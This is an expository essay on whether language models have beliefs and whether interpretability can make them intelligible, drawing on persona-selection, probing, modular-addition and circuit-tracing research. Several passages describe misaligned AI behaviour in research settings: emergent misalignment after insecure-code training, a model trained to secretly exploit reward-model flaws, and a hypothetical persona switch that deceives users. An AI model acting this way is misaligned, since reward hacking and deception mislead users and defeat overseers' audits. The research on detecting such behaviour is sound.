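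This happens because the software picks each token according to its probability. Suppose that after ten questions only a teapot, a kettle and a saucepan fit the answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software would reveal a teapot about half the time. Until it picks, no fact about the game determines which object was "chosen". Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of character. The model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range, so a user can gradually lead a chatbot into a role that its developers never intended, such as a rejected lover or a rogue computer.

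They acknowledge that the example has a limit, because a chatbot that wrote the object down in a hidden monologue would be committed to it. A reasoning model that recorded "teapot" in its chain of thought, and kept it there for the rest of the game, would give the same answer every time. The commitment would still be in the text, though, rather than in any lasting state of the network.

Shanahan has since relaxed his position somewhat. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of what these systems believe, and says that caution becomes less necessary as they gain capabilities.

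### What the persona selection model adds

The 2023 paper is explicitly about the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it leaves open what later training does to the character. This gap matters because people rarely talk to base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, tries to fill it, and credits the basic idea to Shanahan and others. They claim that a network learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If so, much of what a product like Claude does should be predictable from the Assistant's traits.

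The new predictions are about training. If developers train a model to give output y in response to input x, Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of person who would say y in that situation, and to do so in general. For example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states. Nothing about birds implies this, but a person who used those names would probably be living in the nineteenth century.

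The same reasoning covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it express malicious aims elsewhere. It also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The model writes the same code in both cases, but the code is evidence of a bad character only if nobody asked for it to be insecure. A third party reading the hidden text of a conversation could not have predicted these effects, because the change is in the weights.

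Some of the predictions concern the internals. If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent its traits with the same features that it uses for characters in stories. Researchers have found such features for traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm. These features are active when the network reads passages in which people show those traits, and injecting them into the network's activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic too.

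Some results fit this view less well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, answered "No", and then corrected itself and apologised. People seldom do this. Marks and his colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play an Assistant that is knowledgeable but also tends to say "no" to simple questions of this kind, and could not combine the two. That may be right, but a theory that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to errors in portraying it is difficult to refute. They do say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their theory.

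In a more revealing test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of a conversation. The user promises to toss a coin and ask Claude to work out a probability with dice if it lands heads, or to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

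Marks and his colleagues are unsure how to interpret this. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, and the character's traits have spread into the rest of its output. On another, the network has acquired its own preferences and the Assistant is only a mask. A third, intermediate possibility is that training produces a simple mechanism for switching between characters. They imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows of nothing after 2020. If developers trained it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. The product would then deceive its users even though neither character lied, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

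The authors expect heavier post-training to leave more room for behaviour that no persona explains. Developers scaled up post-training a great deal in 2025, but the authors' intuition is that their model predicted behaviour no worse afterwards. They don't claim to have measured this.

### Is anything stable enough to be a belief?

Beliefs are useful for explaining behaviour because they persist. If Anna believes that the shop closes at six, that belief explains why she hurries at half past five and why, at seven, she tells a friend not to bother going. Language models, however, can respond very differently when the wording of a prompt changes slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires.

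Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for judging whether an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the facts where we would expect the model to know them. Coherence means that the model should not represent both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity means that it should represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading its beliefs about geography also works for medicine. The last condition, use, requires the state to influence what the model does.

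Researchers have looked for such a state using probes meant to detect whether the network treats a sentence as true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods and found that probes which did well on plain statements did badly on negated ones. A probe for truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. A probe that detects something else, such as whether the words often occur together, could classify both sentences the same way and still be highly accurate on plain statements.

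When a probe fails, the fault may lie in the probe rather than the network. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that several models had one direction in their activations that separated true from false statements in general, and another that reversed when a statement was negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would mix the two and fail on negated ones. Training on both kinds let the researchers isolate the general direction. This strengthens the case for coherence, but the model still might not use that direction when producing its output.

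Anthropic has found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true, according to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*. A person would presumably check the statement against what they know about bananas. If Claude doesn't, it could in principle call bananas yellow and also reject the statement that they are. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares this to a book that names pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another, so that it makes no sense to ask which the book really thinks.

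How much this counts against belief depends on the theory. For an interpretationist, the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the answers agree. Having two mechanisms is a bigger problem for representationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. They would want to know which mechanism contains the belief. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that disputes about these systems stem from much older disagreements about language and cognition.

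### Replies to the objection

Cappelen and Dever reply to most complaints about irrationality that the same is true of humans. People give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently, and they hold contradictory beliefs. This shows that perfect consistency can't be a requirement for having beliefs. The reply is less persuasive about how much inconsistency is acceptable. We would be worried about someone who denied that 3 + 5 = 8 immediately after confirming it, and we can ordinarily explain a person's contradictions by something else about them, such as a wish not to think about a painful subject.

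Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent. A chatbot that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday has no single goal, but on Tuesday it seems to want to win at chess. This view keeps beliefs and desires within a conversation but makes them short-lived. It also fits poorly with the coin-toss result, where preferences from training appeared in an unfamiliar setting. Alternatively, they suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers. The model would then sometimes say what it does not believe, and its inconsistency would be evidence of lying.

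The persona selection model offers another possible explanation, the character the network plays, which can be more stable than the text of any one conversation. If the Assistant character reliably dislikes harmful requests, that preference explains its refusals in many settings. But a network can also stop playing the character. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it responded with computer code, apparently because it treated the conversation as part of a program.

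Developers can also store the beliefs outside the network. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, plans and goals. The program feeds entries from this record back to the model when choosing an action, and the entries count as beliefs or desires because of their role in that choice. The record persists from one day to the next, and anyone can read it. But the model still has to interpret the entries, so its behaviour may still vary with their wording.

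Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. A chatbot's weights are frozen, so what they store would fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adapt to evidence within a conversation. They distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. A model's weights would store its dispositional beliefs, and its activations would hold its occurrent ones. By Helton's standard, a chatbot might then have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, which would be odd in a person.

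### Reading attitudes from the internals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read a system's propositional attitudes from its internals. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Dallas is in Texas. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, intending to make it true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. The eventual aim is a running log of what a system believes and wants.

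Features of the kind that Anthropic found in the Dallas prompt show only which concepts are active. A network may activate features for Dallas and Texas both when it reads "Dallas is in Texas" and when it reads "Suppose that Dallas were in Mexico, not Texas". A list of active concepts would not show how the network had combined them into a proposition, and even a list of propositions would not show whether it accepted them. We need to know both to predict what it will say next. Chalmers therefore argues that reading concepts is not enough.

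One section of Cappelen and Dever's book argues that mechanistic interpretability cannot help us discover the mental states of language models. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, there may be no single place in the network to look for them. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about the representationalist's prospects. They point out that we have far less behavioural evidence about chatbots than about people, but that we can inspect every internal state of a chatbot, which we can't do with a person.

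## The view that sustained study of the internals will make models intelligible

Producing Chalmers's running log of a model's beliefs would require a much better understanding of how networks compute than anyone has now. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability expect to gain that understanding. They think current models are opaque because the science is young. They also argue that networks should be easier to understand than brains, because researchers can record and alter everything inside a network.

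### The argument from full access

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began one of the first systematic efforts to study the internals of neural networks, likes to say that AI systems are grown more than built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, develops the comparison in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A gardener's choice of species, water and trellis roughly determines where a plant will grow, but not its exact shape. Engineers likewise choose the architecture, data and training algorithm, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms and progress has often depended on new instruments such as the microscope.

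Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field because data on artificial networks is much easier to collect than data on brains. Researchers can switch off specific parts of a network and rerun it on the same input. A neuroscientist who suspects that certain cells store a memory usually cannot switch off just those cells in a person and repeat the same experience.

Full access to a model's internals gives researchers plenty of data, but they still have to work out what to look for. To argue that they can, Amodei points to the field's record. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and they could see that the car neuron drew on wheel neurons for the area below the car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they were held up for some time because most neurons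 were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, then gave them more readable units, including over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. The researchers went on to study circuits, which are groups of features that work together.

This record is good evidence that some obstacles that looked permanent were not, but weaker evidence that the work can be finished. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He also lists economies and human evolution among the systems that we understand in principle but not in detail. Economists have had centuries and plenty of data, and they still cannot reliably predict recessions. A mature science of language models might likewise explain the general principles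 but not every detail.

### A small network explained from end to end

The clearest full success so far is on a much smaller scale. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so it could get the others right only if it had learned a general method.

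A programmer would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns addition into rotation around a circle. Its method uses angles that are multiples of

w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The table that converts each token to a vector supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and the same for the second number, b. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle after a turn through the angle wa or wb. The network that the team studied in most detail relies on only five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

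The attention heads and neurons then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network now has the point reached by making both turns. To score each possible answer c, the final weights apply a third identity, which in effect turns back by c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

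The score for c is the sum of this cosine over the five frequencies.

At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns the point by about 44.6 degrees. Adding 100 therefore turns it through 12 full turns and another 140 degrees, and adding 20 turns it through two full turns and another 172 degrees. Together they leave the point at 312 degrees. Adding 7 also leaves it at 312 degrees, so the angle between the two positions is zero and the cosine is 1. The positions match because 120 and 7 differ by 113, and 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, which return the point to where it started.

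A single frequency would give the right answer only by a narrow margin. At frequency 14, 15 is at 309 degrees, and the cosine of the angle between it and the right answer is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer itself. The other frequencies put 15 at quite different angles, as the table shows for three possible answers to 100 + 20.

| Frequency k | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
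| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A cosine is never greater than 1, and because 113 is prime, every answer except 7 gives a cosine below 1 at every frequency. So 7 must have the highest total. The real network gives the five cosines somewhat different weights, but the right answer still has the highest total as long as the weights are positive.

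### How the team checked the account

A hard enough search through half a million or more scores might turn up a neat formula by luck, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network's performance depended on the parts that their formula describes. The network's loss (the average of −log p that training reduces) rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

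They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. In another test, they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that matter on their account, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, which halved the loss. Removing just those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

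The improvements are especially informative. If the formula had missed some important machinery, deleting everything outside the formula should have made the network worse.

The account also explained a seemingly sudden improvement during training, which researchers call "grokking". The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they looked for them in earlier versions. The network memorised its examples for the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually developed the circular method until about pass 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on those pairs improved suddenly only afterwards, as a part of the training algorithm that favours small weights removed the memorised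 answers.

Millière and Buckner use the case to argue that mechanistic interpretability can explain how networks learn as well as what they do. Nobody watching only the network's answers would have known that the method was forming. But the team could not have predicted when the improvement would come, and it had to analyze the finished network before it could define its measure of progress.

It is also unclear how far such an explanation applies to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same sums. Some one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers on the clock, which would be 56 for a clock of 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. In 2026, researchers were still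 explaining how the frequencies arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network gain an advantage from lucky random starting weights.

Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would probably require automated methods. Unlike a chatbot, their network had only one task and used only one circuit to solve it.

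### Tracing computations in a commercial model

Lindsey and colleagues make the problem manageable by explaining one prompt at a time, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replace the model's neurons with a readable substitute called a "cross-layer transcoder", whose features can influence any later layer directly. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention weights into the substitute and add an error term wherever its activations differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size roughly indicates how much the explanation leaves out.

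The product is an attribution graph, a diagram in which each node is a feature and each line represents the effect of one feature on another. The team prunes the less important nodes and groups the rest by meaning, which takes human judgement. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until an intervention in Claude itself supports it. The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, to avoid fitting the labels to the results.

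Besides the swap that produced "Sacramento", the team ran other tests on the Dallas prompt. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital. They could also turn down the features for Texas and for saying a capital almost independently of each other. This is hard to explain if the model relied only on the memorised shortcut.

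Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected the model to write most of the line and produce a rhyme only at the end, since it generates text one token at a time. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

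The intervention worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the choice of rhyme was active there. The team then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing lines for 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the injected word. For example, a line in a poem about a bot named Claude became "who tried to be helpful and green". However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute may lack features for some of the words.

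This is one of the strongest results in favour of studying internals. The finished poem looks the same whether or not the model improvised, and someone reasoning from next-token prediction might well have guessed that it did.

Some mechanisms were also shared across languages. The team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used largely the same features in the middle of the network, while other features set the language of the answer. The team then replaced the "opposite" features in all three languages with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, but only when the team made the new features several times stronger than normal. One key step in the graph for this prompt works by changing which words the attention heads draw on. The method cannot explain that change because it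 takes the attention weights as given.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in reward models, the networks that predict how highly people will rate an answer. One flaw was a preference for poems followed by a second rhyme about the poem itself, which the researchers had not trained the model to add. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. Suppressing them reduced the probability that the model would begin the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, which the researchers had explicitly trained it to do, most of the influence came through other pathways.

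Amodei hopes that findings like this will lead to a "brain scan" for AI that would reveal problems, such as a tendency to deceive, before a model is released. He describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. It gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they might well have missed the problem.

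### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that very small networks are still not easy to explain. They should be by now if partial explanations of large models are leading towards complete ones. ARC released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. It has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

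ARC uses an unusually strict definition of explaining a network, which requires working out how well it performs from its weights, without running it on examples. The simplest case is a network with ten weights whose task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network's output follows a simple formula, then checked each region. From this it calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Testing the network on random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of trials to reach the same precision.

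In a bigger network, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every case in this way would hardly count as understanding it. ARC therefore also counts, in bits, the surprising facts that an explanation relies on. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, for instance. The total must not exceed the amount of selection that training did to arrive at those weights. The explanation of the ten-weight network came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly within the limit.

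The 432-weight network reads ten numbers in turn, updates 16 neurons after each one, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. If the first two numbers are 0.3 and 1.2, these neurons hold about 0.3 and 0.9. If the third is 0.5, they then hold about 1.2 and 0.

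Other neurons track the maximum with a different number left out. These values are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of those neurons to the 16 in the trained network, and still doesn't know how the trained network solves the problem. Most of the trained network's 11 remaining neurons are more densely connected, and small errors in the approximations matter more as the analysis reaches them.

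ARC points out that language models can easily do these tasks, and it considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding the large ones. That seems right in ARC's sense of "fully". Lindsey and colleagues claim only that a particular mechanism operates on a particular prompt, which they can establish without calculating how often Claude is right about state capitals. Similarly, doctors know a great deal about how the heart pumps blood, though nobody could calculate a patient's life expectancy from their genes alone.

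AlgZoo also makes the success with modular addition look less typical. Mathematicians already understood the circular structure of remainders, and after long training the network had learned a tidy method that gave nearly perfect answers. Much of what a chatbot does, such as judging whether a joke would offend someone, has no comparable mathematics for researchers to recognise in the weights.

### What could make the work faster

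The speed of analysis matters because there is so much to explain. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and Anthropic estimated that each analysis takes a few hours. At three hours each, a million circuits would take one person about 1,500 working years, and the next model would have a new set of circuits.

More people can now share the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, and a website for exploring them. The larger hope is that AI systems will do most of the analysis. They already label features by examining what each one responds to and describing it in words, and Amodei says Anthropic is also working on automating the search for circuits. An AI agent could in principle also propose an explanation, design an intervention to test it, and revise the explanation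 if the test failed.

Interventions are a large advantage here because they let a person check a proposed circuit without trusting the system that proposed it, for example by suppressing the "rabbit" features and seeing whether the rhyme changes. But a successful intervention doesn't show what the explanation has missed. Automation would also leave someone with a million explanations to read. Even if nobody could take them all in, they might be useful for looking up a single behaviour.

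A different approach is to build networks that are easier to read. ARC made the most progress on neurons with few strong connections, which suggests why this might help. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and researchers have fewer paths to trace. These models are less capable than ordinary ones that use the same computing power, and unless that gap narrows a lot, developers will have little reason to replace their best models with sparse ones. A circuit found in a sparse model also may not exist in an ordinary one.

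The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing a third possibility, which still relies on full access to a network's internals but gives up the aim of human understanding. It wants an algorithm that can use a network's weights to estimate how the network will behave, including rare behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on ARC's methods for networks with random weights, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, argues that a neural network "isn't a black box, we have its weights", and that an algorithm using them should do better than one that sees only outputs. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this work. A successful algorithm might predict that a model will fail in one case in a billion without explaining why.

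Amodei's target is also narrower than a complete explanation. In April 2025, he said he would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Researchers could detect a problem without fully explaining the model, much as a doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing how the brain produces speech.

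## The view that language models are inscrutable

People who think that language models are inscrutable would not be surprised that the Alignment Research Center failed to explain a network with 432 weights. Some of them point to the networks' size and to the fact that nobody designed their workings. Others argue that no short explanation of a network exists, or that developers replace the networks faster than anyone can study them. These reasons do not all support the same conclusion, because better methods might make sense of a network that is too big for today's methods but could not find a short explanation if none exists.

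### Size and the lack of a designer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, calls language models "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a table of numbers, and a model's weights fill many such tables. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, gives the example of a block of weights measuring 4096 × 512 × 1024, which is over two billion numbers.

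Size alone can't explain why language models are hard to understand. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and engineers understand it because they designed it in modules and recorded what each module does. Nobody did that for a language model, and training doesn't necessarily produce parts with separate functions. People who share Yudkowsky's worry often add that engineers make complex systems secure by restricting how they build them. Proving anything about a finished system of unknown construction is far harder.

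### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers can learn about a chip from full access to its internals if they ignore the designers' plans. They chose the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip and mapped every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

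Unlike with a brain, the researchers knew what a correct explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that one was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

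The other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the five that Jonas and Kording describe had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical test for influence between areas of the chip correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results how the chip carries out an instruction.

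The study is good evidence that collecting more data does not by itself explain a system, but much weaker evidence that some systems are inscrutable, because engineering students routinely learn how this kind of chip works. Jonas and Kording also suggest that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that someone who already understood binary arithmetic might have looked for an adder and found it.

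Interpretability researchers can do both of these things. Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt because it needs only a couple of facts, and Nanda and colleagues recognised familiar trigonometry in their small network. But they had no designer's plan to check their answers against, so they had to use interventions to make sure they had not found another "Donkey Kong transistor".

### Could anything more readable do the same job?

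1a3orn writes that Yudkowsky and others see how opaque these matrices are and conclude that researchers should look for a more readable way to build AI. 1a3orn doubts that there is one. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of a huge number of simple connected units. Humans evolved large heads even though this made childbirth dangerous, and birds, which could not carry the extra weight, evolved smaller, more tightly packed neurons. Programmers spent decades writing specialised software for tasks such as translation and image recognition, and neural networks overtook it within a few years. 1a3orn admits that this does not prove that intelligence needs such networks, but asks what the alternative would predict.

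Matrices are among the easier systems of this kind to study, because a language model's layers run in a fixed order, while biological neurons fire at different times. 1a3orn thinks the remaining difficulty comes mostly from what the network has learned. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would need to represent most of what people write about, whatever it was made of. That would fit Amodei's observation that the patterns AI systems find in DNA and protein sequences are often difficult for people to understand.

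Even if 1a3orn is right that giving up matrices would not help, the matrices would be no easier to read. 1a3orn concedes that this could be very bad news, but argues that inscrutability is a fact about our ignorance, not about the networks. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired at Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of observations, yet Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion. This is a fair warning against giving up early. But Kepler succeeded because the planets follow short laws, and people who think networks are inscrutable doubt that anything so short describes a language model.

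### The argument that no short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times less. If a paragraph captured what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for software to recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

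Proponents of this view also compare models with people. A driver who parks in one space rather than the one beside it often can't say why, because many small influences affected the choice. An AI system's decision might likewise have too many causes to list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people could mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts, so even a correct explanation might be too long to help anyone.

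An explanation can be shorter if it leaves out the exceptions, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think the danger often lies in the exceptions. An explanation that correctly predicts a chatbot's behaviour on 999 of every 1,000 requests will be wrong about a thousand requests a day if the chatbot handles a million.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, is more pessimistic. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although researchers might find some interesting clues. He hoped instead for AI systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret.

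*The limited upside of interpretability* bases a related argument on computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems can't be predicted any faster than by running them. The Collatz problem from number theory illustrates this. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, starting from 27 takes 111, and starting from 28 takes 18. Although the procedure is simple, nobody has found a general formula for the number of steps, or even proved that every number reaches 1. If an AI system's interactions with the world are like this, the best way to find out what it will do is to run it. According to the post, rougher models might still make reliable predictions.

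### What a long file leaves open

A network can be understandable even if it can't be shortened. Anyone can understand how a telephone directory works, even though nobody could compress one into a paragraph. Similarly, much of a language model's enormous file may hold facts, and the procedures that use them could be much simpler.

Pavlick (2024), in *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models*, describes an experiment she ran with Jack Merullo and Carsten Eickhoff to test whether a model learns each capital city separately, as a response to particular wordings, or applies one operation that turns any country into its capital. The researchers took the operation that produced "Warsaw" in answer to a question about Poland and applied it while the model was processing nonsense words with "China" in the middle. The model produced "Beijing". One sentence can therefore describe the operation, even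 though the list of capitals is no shorter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hypothesize that neural networks in general contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that AI systems reason by processes people could understand. Nobody has settled the question for language models as a whole. Retrieving a capital is a favourable case, and models may not perform less regular tasks in ways people can understand.

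Hendrycks and Hiscott do not claim that models will always be unintelligible. They compare AI research with meteorology, which does not follow individual molecules, and recommend looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. They report using such patterns to change models' behaviour. They also point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any one component.

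Their case against working from the details upwards relies heavily on that approach's past results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did a single task. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. This shows that the explanation was incomplete, but not that a complete one would have been too long to understand. Researchers using later methods have also found intermediate steps that hold up when tested by intervention, as in the Dallas prompt.

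### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit that explains its answer, finding the circuit might take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem mathematically. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, much like the feedforward layers of a transformer. A circuit in their sense is any subset of the neurons. In one of their problems, someone has a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and must find a circuit C of no more than u neurons for which

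C(x) = M(x)

In other words, the circuit must give the same answer as the whole network when it runs alone on that input.

Language models have too many possible circuits to try each one. Each neuron is either in a circuit or not, so a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible circuits. That is about a million for 20 neurons and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 1.7 million neurons.

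Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which suggests that no cleverer method can avoid most of this work in every case. A method that solved every case quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is still hard when the network has few layers, or when a circuit close to the smallest is good enough. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer is also hard. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, not just one, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still.

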